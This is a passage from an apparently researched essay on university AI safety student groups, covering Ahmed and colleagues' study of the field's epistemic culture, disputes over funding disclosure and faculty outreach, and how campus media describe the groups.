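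Part of the dispute is over who gets to use the name "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that defining the term as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems conflicts with how people and organizations in the field talk. A club that studied biased hiring software would be an AI safety group under that definition, but few of the student groups' funders or organizers would count it as one.

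### Ahmed's study of the wider community

The main academic study is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues (2024). They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Their main claim is that recruiting people and producing ideas reinforce each other.

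The paper by Ahmed and colleagues opens with an imaginary computer science student who cares about ethics, joins a campus organization and reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The student then finds the online forums, decides to work on risks from AI, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. Ahmed and colleagues say this approximates a very real path. It probably does, since some former members of Harvard's group describe something close to it, but the example doesn't show how many people follow the path or how many leave after the reading group.

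The team began the work in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, describes a second project with the same colleagues, on how alignment researchers work. On the podcast, Ahmed said most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest, and not all of them identified as effective altruists. Some people she had met over the years even wore the movement's merchandise while saying they just liked the community. She thought many wanted somewhere to discuss these ideas and be taken seriously. Former Harvard members also credit the friends they made, but Ahmed's account is stronger evidence because, as a critic, she has no reason to flatter the groups.

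Ahmed also wanted leading figures in the field to say what society would lose if they were wrong, including the time and careers of the people who had followed them. Organizers seldom raise this question. They count a student who changes career because of a group as a success, but if the danger turns out to be small, that student's time and career would be part of the loss.

Ahmed's other main complaint was about disclosure. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), an interview with several researchers, she said she and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest leaving out a project's connection to effective altruism. She contrasted this with the disclosures that accompany research funded by the tobacco industry. She also said some computer science professors had taken money from Bankman-Fried's fund without looking into the ideas behind it.

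Mukobi's 2022 email to Stanford students fits this pattern, although he also had an innocent reason, which was to reach people outside effective altruism. Naming the group's funder on the application form would fix much of the problem and have no downside.

The study may be right, but its reviewers were probably more sympathetic than usual. It appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, said the process was deliberately supportive of work that had struggled to get published, partly because earlier reviewers thought it too negative or too general.

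The study and the newspaper article are not independent either. Tiku quoted Ahmed, and Ahmed said on the podcast that her team's work had partly inspired the Washington Post's reporting on campuses. Agreement between the study and the article is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

No organizer seems to have published a detailed reply to the study. When someone posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a reader complained that the main point was hard to find. The most substantial response, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), accepts much of the study's description but criticizes Ahmed's team for setting no minimum standards for research. It proposes some, such as requiring researchers to share their materials publicly so that outsiders can check claims that now depend on trust and reputation. Student groups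 could fairly easily adopt that rule for their own projects.

### "Unaligned AI professors"

Tiku quoted part of a sentence from Mukobi's founding plan to show how the movement kept its distance from academia. He planned to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", meaning professors who didn't share the group's concerns. The full sentence is milder. Mukobi made an exception for asking professors to let the group speak briefly at the start of a class, and he meant the policy to last only until the group had a more solid reputation, and perhaps until relations improved between people working on alignment and those working on capabilities.

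The quotation was accurate, but it left out the conditions, which made a temporary policy look permanent. The policy is still a problem with those conditions included, because a new group that avoids professors who disagree with it will hear fewer good objections when its members know least.

In 2024–25, Yixiong and Parv found no professors at Georgia Tech who were actively interested in AI safety, but the university's group now works closely with professors. Tom Conte, an associate dean, told Georgia Tech's news service in April 2026 that the group had put the university at the forefront of the debate about responsible AI. Georgia Tech's organizers may never have had a policy like that of Stanford's group, so this doesn't show that Stanford's group changed its policy.

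Working with professors also doesn't fully answer Edwards's criticism. Professors who agree to help are likely to be sympathetic already, and supervising a student's experiment is different from examining the case for catastrophe. Georgia Tech's organizers probably came closer to what he wanted with their tabletop exercise for sceptical senior faculty.

Harvard's AI safety student group and the Berkman Klein Center held a series of events together in spring 2025, according to the centre's *Student Leaders In AI*. That autumn, the centre was starting work on the tensions between people who want to speed AI up, people who worry about its safety, and sceptics of both (Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

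### How campuses describe the groups

Early student journalism relied on the groups' own members. The Harvard Crimson's March 2023 article on the Harvard group quoted the founder, his deputy and one other member, partly from written statements. It quoted no critics and nobody who had left the fellowship. Student reporters can find people who dropped out more easily than organizers can, since they may live in the same building and those who dropped out are the least likely to answer an organizer's survey.

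University news offices have a different weakness in that they exist partly to promote the university. The April 2026 article from Georgia Tech presents the group as a way into research and a force for responsible AI. It mentions misuse in warfare, but not extinction, effective altruism or the group's funders. It says more than 70 students take part in the fellowship each semester. Judging by the group's own figures for 2025–26, that is closer to the number who started than the number who finished.

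By late 2026 a student newspaper could treat a group's leader as an expert on AI safety. In her Daily Bruin column *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026), Amelia Zai argued that university laboratories with industry partners should think harder about the harm their work might do. She wrote after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September set off a wave of public concern. Zai quoted Max Mendoza, the president of Bruin AI Safety, who said that companies had no social or economic incentive to build safety into their models. She also quoted William Chang, a doctoral student who founded the university's machine learning club and doubts that superintelligence is near.

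Two student interviews in an opinion column can't show what most UCLA students think, but the column is more recent evidence of an AI safety group there than the directory's rating from March. Chang was sceptical about superintelligence but shared part of Mendoza's worry. He told Zai that if OpenAI didn't build the next powerful chatbot, somebody else would.
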